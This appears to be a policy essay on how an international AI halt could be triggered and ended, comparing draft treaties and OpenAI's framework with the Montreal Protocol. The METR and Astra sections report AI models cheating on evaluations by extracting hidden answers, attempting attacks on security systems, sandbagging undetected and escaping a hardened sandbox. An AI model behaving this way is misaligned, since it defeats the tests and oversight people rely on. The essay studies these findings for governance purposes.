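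Before a halt, governments would need the kind of advice that TEAP gives on replacing chemicals. Advisers would have to work out which activities to stop, such as training larger models or using existing ones to build their successors. They would also have to estimate how quickly developers could stop without causing other damage, and what hospitals, laboratories and businesses would lose.

The UN panel's preliminary report identifies some points where governments could apply controls. A single company has at least 80 per cent of the world market at each of several steps in the supply chain: ASML for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC for making leading-edge chips and NVIDIA for designing AI chips. These steps are even more concentrated than CFC production was. But the panel notes that nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine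 how it behaves. Governments could probably stop the training of new models more easily than the use of existing ones.

The panel's evidence on substitutes is encouraging, because many of the benefits it describes come from narrow systems built for one task. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and another system has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease. The panel considers such systems easier to govern in high-stakes fields. A TEAP for AI could review each use, as the ozone experts did with foams and solvents, and identify which ones narrow or existing models can serve and which need a more powerful model.

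The cost of a halt would be the hardest part to assess. The panel cites forecasts that AI will add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, and others that it will raise world output by 5 to 7 per cent. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. A halt would give up only the gains that depend on models not yet built, and the forecasts don't estimate those separately. The economics panel of 1989 couldn't estimate the total cost of ending CFCs either, but it could price the substitutes.

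None of the existing bodies is well placed to do this work. The UN panel can form working groups and consult outside experts informally, and it plans a brief on governance instruments and their effectiveness. That brief might come closest to a TEAP report, although the panel admits that evidence on what works is limited. The national institutes know how to test models, but judging how an industry could manage without them is a different skill.

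Most of the relevant knowledge is inside companies, which produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) also depended on knowledge held by companies, but the firms whose engineers it recruited already had to cut their use of CFCs and needed help to comply. AI developers are under no treaty obligation to train fewer or smaller models, so an engineer who helped a panel work out how they could do this would mainly be helping to restrict her own employer.

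## What finding could an AI halt be tied to?

The ozone panels could compare policies because one quantity, the chlorine in the stratosphere, linked the treaty's limits to ozone loss. Scientists could also measure the gases that supplied this chlorine by sampling ordinary air, without a manufacturer's permission.

AI has nothing like this. Governments can count the chips that train a model, but the harm depends on what the model can do, who gets to use it and how well its safeguards work. Nobody has a conversion rate between these, as the ozone depletion potential was for different gases. A halt would therefore have to depend on a less direct finding. There are five main candidates:

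| Finding | What someone measures | Who holds the data | How to game it | How closely it tracks the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Arithmetic operations used to train a model | Developers and data centre operators | Move work to a stage that doesn't count | Loosely, and less each year |
| Measured capability | Results on tests of dangerous skills | Developers, and testers they admit | Train on the tests, or hold the model back during them | Fairly closely, for dangers someone has foreseen |
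| Incidents | Actual harm and near misses | Developers and victims | Stop looking, or don't report | Closely, but late |
| Failure to show safety | Whether the developer's evidence meets a standard | Developers | Select the evidence | Closely, if reviewers can check it |
| A panel's overall judgement | Experts' view of all the evidence | Mostly developers, since the panel sees what they disclose | Influence appointments, withhold evidence | Possibly closely, but outsiders can't verify it |

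### Training computation

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each token (fragment of text) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk", so this model would fall just below the threshold.

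Suppose the developer then uses another 3 × 10²⁴ operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ exceeds the limit only if the rule counts this later stage. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in their review of treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, that experts disagree about whether it should. A developer could stay within a badly drafted limit by moving work to a stage that the rule doesn't count.

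Most of the proposals in the review use a computation limit anyway, because outsiders have some chance of detecting a large training run. Such a run needs many specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. But the limit is only an "initial filter" that picks out the models that deserve a closer look.

The filter also goes out of date as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a limit of 10²⁵ operations would permit a model that would originally have taken 8 × 10²⁵. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel could lower the limit whenever a model matched an earlier one's test results with less computation. The paper opposes using the tests to trigger a halt directly, because evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of. But the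 revised limit would be only as reliable as the tests, so governments that chose to limit computation because capability is hard to measure would face the same difficulty at each revision.

### One model, three time horizons

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length means how long the task would take a skilled person, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. Testers give the model software tasks of different lengths, fit a curve to its successes and failures, and find the length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate.

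Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its interim submissions to discover what the hidden tests contained. METR's standard practice is to count such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the result in two other ways. Suppose a treaty halted frontier training once any model's time horizon passed 24 hours:

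| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Does the halt begin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | **Yes** |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | **Yes** |

The same model, on the same tasks, would have triggered a halt under two of the scorings but not the third. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

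A model's estimated time horizon can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 24 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If testers count cheating as failure, the success rate is 30 per cent and the time horizon is probably below 24 hours. If they leave out the four tasks it cheated on, the model has solved three of six, so the horizon is about 24 hours. If they count cheating as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is longer. Test suites contain few very long tasks, so a handful of disputed results can change the estimate substantially.

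Governments could agree on the scoring method in advance, as the tuna commissions did with their formulas. This would end the argument over which estimate to use, but the estimate would still be uncertain, because even the standard scoring gives an interval that includes 24 hours. The standard scoring also gives a model a lower score when it breaks the rules more often, so a model can move further from the trigger as its behaviour gets worse. A treaty that used this measure would need a separate limit on cheating.

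METR instead made a judgement based on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says that this review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR warns readers not to mistake the exercise for formal oversight.

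Even the cheating was ambiguous evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misconduct, but said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did misbehave less. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, Sol attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

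However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose without being noticed, it succeeded. These results don't show that Astra hides its abilities unprompted, and it behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's other tests. But a capability trigger works only if the model tries its best when tested, and testers can no longer assume that it does.

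### What OpenAI did at its own threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already ties a halt to what a model can do. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. The same rule applies to biological and chemical weapons and to AI that can improve itself. An internal safety group weighs all the evidence rather than using a single score as the cut-off, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

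On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and allowed other work to continue.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It cited both the evidence about Astra and the breach of Hugging Face by other OpenAI models in July, so the pause can't be attributed to the threshold alone. The new safeguards also required a lot of computation, with monitoring alone adding roughly 20 per cent to the amount needed to run the models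 it covered.

OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored perfectly on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

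The company had already restarted the large training run on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It judged that its new safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough to allow the release.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise is debatable. The framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and by its own account it put them in place. But OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that the company was still rewriting it in mid-August. When the framework came out, ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the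 safeguards would work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

Although the threshold had no single number, it led to action within weeks because the company acted on a suspicion without waiting for proof. It did not lead to a lasting halt because the company that wanted to release the model also decided when the safeguards were adequate. A treaty would have to give that decision to someone else.

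A treaty that bound every developer to the same rule could also remove the need for one of the framework's exceptions. The exception lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

Some capability thresholds can only be confirmed too late to be useful in an emergency. One of the framework's two tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model has produced a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and has sustained that pace for several months. By the time anyone could report this finding, AI research would have been running at five times its 2024 speed for months. The other test, whether the model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, could give an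 earlier warning but is harder to define precisely.

### Incidents

Incidents happen in the real world, so nobody has to argue about whether a test resembles it. They are also the evidence most likely to move politicians. The Hugging Face breach helped to slow OpenAI down, and the company's framework alone might have had less effect. Incidents resemble the Antarctic ozone hole, which alarmed governments but varied too much from year to year to guide the details of policy. A year with few AI incidents might mean that the models were safe, or that they had not yet had the opportunity to cause harm.

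The number of recorded incidents also depends on how closely a company monitors its models. Before the breach, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and testing in which its models used tools. Afterwards it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. If a halt depended on the number of incidents a company recorded, this improvement would have brought the halt closer, while a company that kept poor records would have looked safe. A government could also make its own laboratories look safe by classifying incidents there.

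At the summit in Barbados in November 2026, António Guterres called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Companies would have more reason to be open if near misses had no automatic consequences and only the most serious events could trigger a halt. An attack on another organisation would be a better trigger than a fault inside a laboratory, because the victim can report it too. The greater weakness of using incidents as triggers is that the worst one might be irreversible, and a halt that waited for it would then be useless.

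### Who has to prove what

The fourth candidate, a failure to show that a system is safe, reverses the burden of proof. Development stops unless the developer shows that it is safe to continue, whereas computation limits, capability tests and incidents normally require someone to show danger first.

Who has to prove the case can decide the outcome even when everyone accepts the same data. METR's standard scoring for Sol gives an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which spans the 24-hour limit. If an authority has to show with 95 per cent confidence that the model is over the limit, it fails because the interval starts at 5 hours, and training continues. If the developer has to show with the same confidence that the model is under the limit, it also fails, because the interval extends to 40 hours, and training stops.

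Scholefield and colleagues contrast requiring evidence of danger with requiring evidence of safety. Luca Righetti, a researcher, assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger. He argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. It may, for example, answer biology questions well and still be no help to someone trying to make a weapon. Righetti therefore recommends first identifying evidence that would convince sceptics, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI help could make a bioweapon, and then designing practical tests based on it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed a global limit on training computation, instead want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety".

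Miotti and Wasil's rule gives better incentives because it requires a developer to prove safety, which gives the developer a reason to pay for good tests and open its systems to reviewers. If others had to prove danger, the developer would gain from weak tests and limited access. But nobody can prove safety in the strict sense. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has found no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. If a treaty demanded a guarantee, the halt would begin on the day the treaty entered into force. Some campaigners want that, but a state that agrees to a conditional halt presumably expects to meet the condition for a while.

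A workable standard would therefore have to accept less than proof. One possibility is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or release. OpenAI also held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its own standards. This process is close to Miotti and Wasil's rule, except that the developer reviews its own case.

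An outside panel could review such cases or make the fifth kind of finding, an overall judgement of risk. A panel can consider dangers that no test covers, and it can decide how much weight to give an unreliable estimate, as METR did with Sol. But a judgement about AI in general would make a poor trigger. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. If a treaty had made that warning its trigger, frontier development would have stopped the day the panel published it. Knowing this, the members might well have written something else. They could more easily defend an answer to a narrower question, such as whether developers have adequate safeguards for models at OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity.

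Governments could also combine the candidates. A developer would have to show that a model was safe if its training computation exceeded a set threshold. Below that threshold, the authorities would have to show that the model was dangerous. Because the threshold would determine only who had the burden of proof, an error in it would matter less than if it triggered a halt by itself.

### Thresholds and red lines since Seoul

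Governments have been trying to agree on thresholds since the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, 27 governments and the European Union undertook to identify common thresholds for severe risk. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but it ended without any. Separately, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese firm Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The promise was voluntary, and each company could choose its own thresholds.

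The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, among them ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used to do, and to set up ways to enforce these limits. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN panel, announced the call at the General Assembly. It gave examples, such as systems that copy themselves without human control, but left governments to choose and define the red lines.

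A red line still needs a test that shows when someone has crossed it. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds only for dangers that evaluators can measure. It lists self-replication as a subject for research because the company did not think it understood the threat well enough to set a threshold. Governments could probably agree to ban uncontrolled self-replication sooner than they could agree on which laboratory results would show that a model is capable of it.

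Support for common limits grew during 2026 but did not produce an agreement. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for shared safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Two weeks later President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

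Talks on autonomous weapons, a much older subject, ended in November with a decision to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Three days later, with five weeks left before the red lines deadline, Guterres told the Security Council that governments needed to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Ministers had taken on much the same tasks in Seoul.

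A smaller group may act first. President Macron said in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris Call for AI Security, dpa-AFX reports. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market. If enough large markets adopted this rule, it could put pressure on developers whose governments refused to sign, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade bans gave countries outside the treaty a reason to join.

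## How do draft AI agreements connect expert findings to a halt?

Researchers who have drafted or outlined AI treaties since 2023 disagree about who should decide whether development is safe enough to continue, a decision OpenAI made for itself with Astra. They also disagree about what should happen if nobody decides.

Most of these proposals would restrict frontier development from the day they took effect, regardless of what any panel had found. Experts would later tighten the limits or help decide when to lift them. Scholefield and colleagues instead recommend a treaty that lets development continue until experts object.

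### A yearly review with no panel

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a complete treaty text for governments to sign. Later papers credit it jointly to Miotti and Akash Wasil. It would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as outside audits and estimates of the probability of an accident. Human-level AI would be illegal regardless of how much computation it takes. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so governments would also have to withdraw existing models above the limit.

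The Parties must meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. Miotti expects them to lower it as training becomes more efficient. But the treaty doesn't appoint anyone to tell the Parties how far algorithms have improved, and it has no voting rule for changing the limit. Its review duty is therefore weaker than the Montreal Protocol's, under which the Parties have their panels' reports to consult. If the Parties can't agree on a change, the limit stays the same and permits more capable models every year as algorithms improve.

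The Parties also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would adjust the limits itself. It could lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in most or all fields. The draft doesn't explain how this power fits with the governments' yearly review. The agency would also judge its own work, since it would research how to control these systems and then decide whether that research had succeeded.

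Another article requires each state to prepare for an emergency. Governments must develop the ability to detect and stop a dangerous training run, or to cut off online access to a dangerous model, and must test their plans regularly. Each state decides for itself when to use its plan, so governments would not have agreed on what finding would start a halt.

### A pause that safety institutes can order

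Scholefield and colleagues use a computation threshold to decide which models need supervision, not which to ban. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold, choose how to measure computation, and revise both when necessary. The institutes or other public bodies would test any model above the threshold at agreed intervals during training, with access to its internal workings. If the institutes concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, through loss of control, malfunction or misuse, governments would have to make sure its development paused. Ideally the treaty would apply to military models too.

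On paper this is close to an automatic rule, because the pause follows the finding without a vote. But it applies to one model at a time, so a rival whose model passed the tests could carry on, and an institute would only have to defend a conclusion about a system it had examined.

The proposal is a list of recommendations rather than a treaty text, and it leaves the burden of proof unclear. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that the developer has to prove the model is acceptable. But governments are required to impose a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that the institutes have to prove the risk. A treaty would have to specify who bears the burden, because that would determine what happens when tests are inconclusive, as METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol were.

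It would also have to define "unacceptable". Scholefield and colleagues suggest that the institutes could require developers to show that risks are below a stated level. Their example is an American goal for nuclear reactors, which is to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model with any confidence.

Relying on national institutes creates another difficulty. Researchers cited in the review expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. A government could then protect its own developers without a formal veto by putting pressure on the officials who do the testing. China is outside the institutes' international network and had no official institute when the review appeared in 2025, though researchers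 had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

The review also describes a framework convention, proposed by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, that bases its limits on levels of risk instead of amounts of computation. Only an international laboratory could develop systems above a "tolerable" level of risk. Nobody could develop systems above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from their treaty.

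### Limits that one official can change at once

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably be catastrophic. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the idea of waiting for a warning before halting development. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring than controlling training. Their limits therefore apply from the start:

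| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved techniques and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Over 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Over 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

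People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, all of which Miotti's treaty would have prohibited.

An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would set overall policy and could act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and test models day to day. The Council would appoint its head, the Director-General, for four years, and any Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

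The technical body's tests are supposed to show whether the limits need to change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, the Parties would have to reduce the 10²⁴ limit to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. The agreement bans research into more efficient training methods, but Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue anyway.

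The Director-General normally proposes changes. If inaction "poses a security risk", however, he or she can immediately change the computation limits, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also want regulators to be able to revise computation limits quickly. They cite as a precedent the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the computation threshold without full approval from the European Parliament. The MIRI draft gives a single official a similar power over the United States and China, but only for a month.

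### An invented finding, day by day

Suppose the technical body tests a new model that took 10²³ operations to train. This is well within the limit, but the model performs as well as older ones that took 10²⁴. Its developer has evidently found a training method ten times as efficient. Anyone who trained a model with it up to the legal limit could build something much more capable than the agreement was meant to permit. Meanwhile, an American laboratory is halfway through an approved run of 5 × 10²³ operations.

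| Day | Both governments approve the change | The United States or China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tests reveal the more efficient method | Same |
| 1 | The Director-General lowers the limit to 10²³, and the American laboratory must stop its run | Same |
| 2 to 30 | The two governments study the results and negotiate | Same |
| 31 | The limit stays at 10²³, and the run remains illegal | The limit returns to 10²⁴ for everyone |

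A refusal could make the thirty-day stop almost worthless. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so 1,600 could perform 10²⁴ in the same time. The American laboratory has 2.5 × 10²³ operations left and, with 1,600 chips, could finish them in less than two days once the old limit returned.

A government that opposes the change might not have to wait until day 31, because the Council members' general veto over the technical body doesn't clearly exclude the first thirty days. According to the accompanying commentary, the body can decide quickly, but its decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". If the veto applies from the start, either government could cancel the new limit on day 2. But nothing in the article stops the Director-General from making the same change again on day 31. The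 Council can dismiss the Director-General, but presumably only by consensus, so a government acting alone would have to veto each new attempt.

Even after a successful veto, laboratories could not train freely. Every new run above 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If Washington rejected the lower limit and Beijing supported it, Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve any new American run that used the efficient method, and American inspectors could do the same if the positions were reversed. The draft doesn't make clear whether the half-finished run, which both sides had already approved, would need approval again.

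### Orders that last until someone blocks them

The technical body can also order a pause in one training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the body judges that the runs can safely continue. In the example, it could stop the American laboratory by pausing every run that used the new method, without changing the 10²⁴ limit. Either government could presumably veto the order, but if neither did, the pause would continue, whereas a change to the limits would lapse after thirty days.

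The difference matters because governments may prefer to avoid taking a position. A government that privately wanted a run to continue could let a lower limit expire without explanation, but it would have to object openly to end a pause. Because the pause order stays in force unless governments object, it is stronger than the better-known thirty-day power.

The draft's firmest rule requires AI hardware to be switched off if the technical body concludes that inspectors cannot tell whether the hardware is doing prohibited work. This would stop people from using existing models on those chips as well as training new ones. Chip factories that the body cannot monitor must also stop making AI chips. Inspectors can probably judge whether they can monitor hardware or a factory more easily than they can judge how dangerous a new model is. The rule also discourages obstruction, since a state that kept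 inspectors away from its chips would lose the use of them.

The most drastic measures need no joint finding. A Party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement may sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware. Scher and colleagues describe this as a last resort, to be used after measures such as sanctions except in an emergency. The Council reviews the action only afterwards, whereas a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's consensus in advance. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could still claim the right to attack the site based on its own intelligence, and China could do the same if the United States blocked one. Scher and colleagues state this power explicitly because they think it will deter violations, but it means a disputed assessment could start a military conflict.

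### Who decides when a halt ends?

The MIRI agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt, including an established consensus among experts that methods for controlling superintelligence are effective, and a research field with years of success in solving related problems. They would also like strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop the technology. World leaders would settle the details. Since the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt by refusing to relax the limits.

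Finke looks more closely at how such an agreement might end. He surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds that none specifies what achievements would end it. Their exit clauses are mostly for states that want to leave early. AI negotiators therefore have few models for a condition such as "when experts agree that it is safe".

He judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance. The first is accuracy, or how well a condition reflects whether governments have dealt with the risks, even if companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer. The second is whether it preserves sovereignty, because a state that changes its mind about AI will want a way out. The third is verifiability, which means that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. The fourth is precedent, the condition's record in earlier treaties.

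| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | **High** | Medium | Medium | Low |
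| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These ratings are Finke's judgement alone, and some are debatable. He gives the absence of incidents a medium score for accuracy, although he points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately. He also doubts that a period without incidents under the limits would show that development without them would be safe.

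Expert consensus falls under progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI. An expert council could estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction within, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement, though hardly anyone could check such an estimate. The limits would end if the agreement no longer made a substantial difference to the risk.

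Finke also considers giving the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove that a type of AI system will not produce harmful output, or fully explain its output from the concepts it uses internally. Another possibility is to test whether people can trick a model into giving harmful answers.

Finke's own example shows how such a test could mislead. In one trial, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When an open challenge let the public try, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had allowed governments to relax their limits based on the first result, they might have done so just before learning that the safeguards were inadequate. Finke doesn't recommend any of these tests as sufficient by itself.

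He would instead keep the limits in force for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. Seeing how the limits affected safety research might help the organisation set them. The Parties would then decide whether to accept its proposal. If they could not agree, they could extend the arrangement for two years or end it.

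The Parties keep the final decision partly because some are likely to be more worried about AI than others. Finke thinks requiring their agreement would guard against conditions that were too lax or too strict. He also assumes no government could remotely switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for a government that broke the agreement would be damage to its reputation. A government that strongly disagreed with the organisation could start training again. Leaving the decision to the Parties makes it less likely that a government will be bound by a rule it never accepted, though it could still restart training.

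Finke says the agreement should end after five years, so if the Parties agreed on neither the conditions nor the extension, the limits would apparently end too. This is a weakness of the plan, because states that wanted to resume development would have little reason to compromise. Finke also warns that if an agreement has a fixed time limit and developers expect it to lapse, they can spend its last years preparing to expand. He suggests letting a smaller group of Parties approve the next phase if unanimity seems unlikely. That would make deadlock less common but give the outvoted states more reason to withdraw.

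### The drafts beside the Montreal Protocol

The table groups the main mechanisms by the strength of trigger each most closely fits. The MIRI draft appears more than once because it gives different powers to the same technical body.

| Mechanism | Who makes the finding | Who decides | If nobody decides | Who can block a change | Nearest strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | The Parties, using their panels' reports | The Parties | The old limit stays | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | Review duty and legal precondition |
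| Miotti, yearly review | Not specified | The Parties | The old limit stays | Not specified | Review duty |
| Scholefield, model pause | Safety institutes | The same institutes, and governments carry it out | Unclear if the tests are inconclusive | Nobody, formally | Automatic rule for one model |
| MIRI, urgent change to limits | Technical body | Director-General for thirty days, then the Council | The change lapses | The United States or China | Default rule for thirty days, then legal precondition |
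| MIRI, pause order | Technical body | Technical body | The pause continues | The United States or China | Default rule |
| MIRI, unverifiable hardware | Technical body | No separate decision | The hardware stays off | Possibly the United States or China | Between a default and an automatic rule |
| Finke, end of five years | New organisation | The Parties | The limits apparently end | Any Party, unless a smaller group can decide | Review duty with an expiry date |

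The MIRI draft and Finke's plan give opposite results when governments disagree about ending a halt. Under the MIRI draft the halt continues, because relaxing the limits requires both the United States and China to agree. Under Finke's plan it expires. Negotiators would therefore have strong views about the exit clause, even if they accepted the same limits and trusted the same experts.

The Montreal Protocol also began with agreed controls, which its Parties used assessments to tighten. In this respect it resembles the Miotti and MIRI drafts more than a dormant halt protocol. But the 1987 controls took effect gradually, which gave companies time to adapt. The AI drafts would immediately ban the largest training runs, including runs of a size that developers had already carried out. Governments would therefore have to make the hardest concession before any treaty panel had reported.

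The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would require less at first, since developers could continue unless the institutes objected. But governments would have to commit to accepting a later pause without knowing which country's model it would affect. They could therefore sign while still disagreeing about how dangerous AI was, provided they trusted the institutes to judge each case fairly.

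Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not ready to sign their agreement. They suggest reaching it in stages, beginning with measures to build confidence and make AI development more transparent. But governments would move to the next stage as political will grew, and no expert finding would oblige them to do so.

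## Would an assessment be fast enough and independent enough to decide on a halt?

Any agreement that relies on a finding also relies on experts to reach it in time and on governments not to interfere with it. The ozone panels reported on a problem that developed over decades, and the Parties still took a year and a half to turn the reports into binding limits.

### Eighteen months

Governments began to review the first panel reports in Nairobi on 28 August 1989. They adopted tighter limits in London ten months later, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, just over 18 months after the review began. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* did not require the first cut in the new CFC schedule, to half the 1986 level, until January 1995.

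The delay did some harm. The 1989 synthesis estimated that 18 months of emissions at the then-current rate would add seven or eight years to the atmosphere's recovery. But the finding stayed valid while governments negotiated, because CFCs had the same effect on ozone in 1991 as in 1989.

A finding about AI could be out of date much sooner. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Over 18 months, that length would grow by a factor of about 6 at the slower rate (2^(18/7)) and about 23 at the faster one (2^(18/4)).

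| Delay | Example | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
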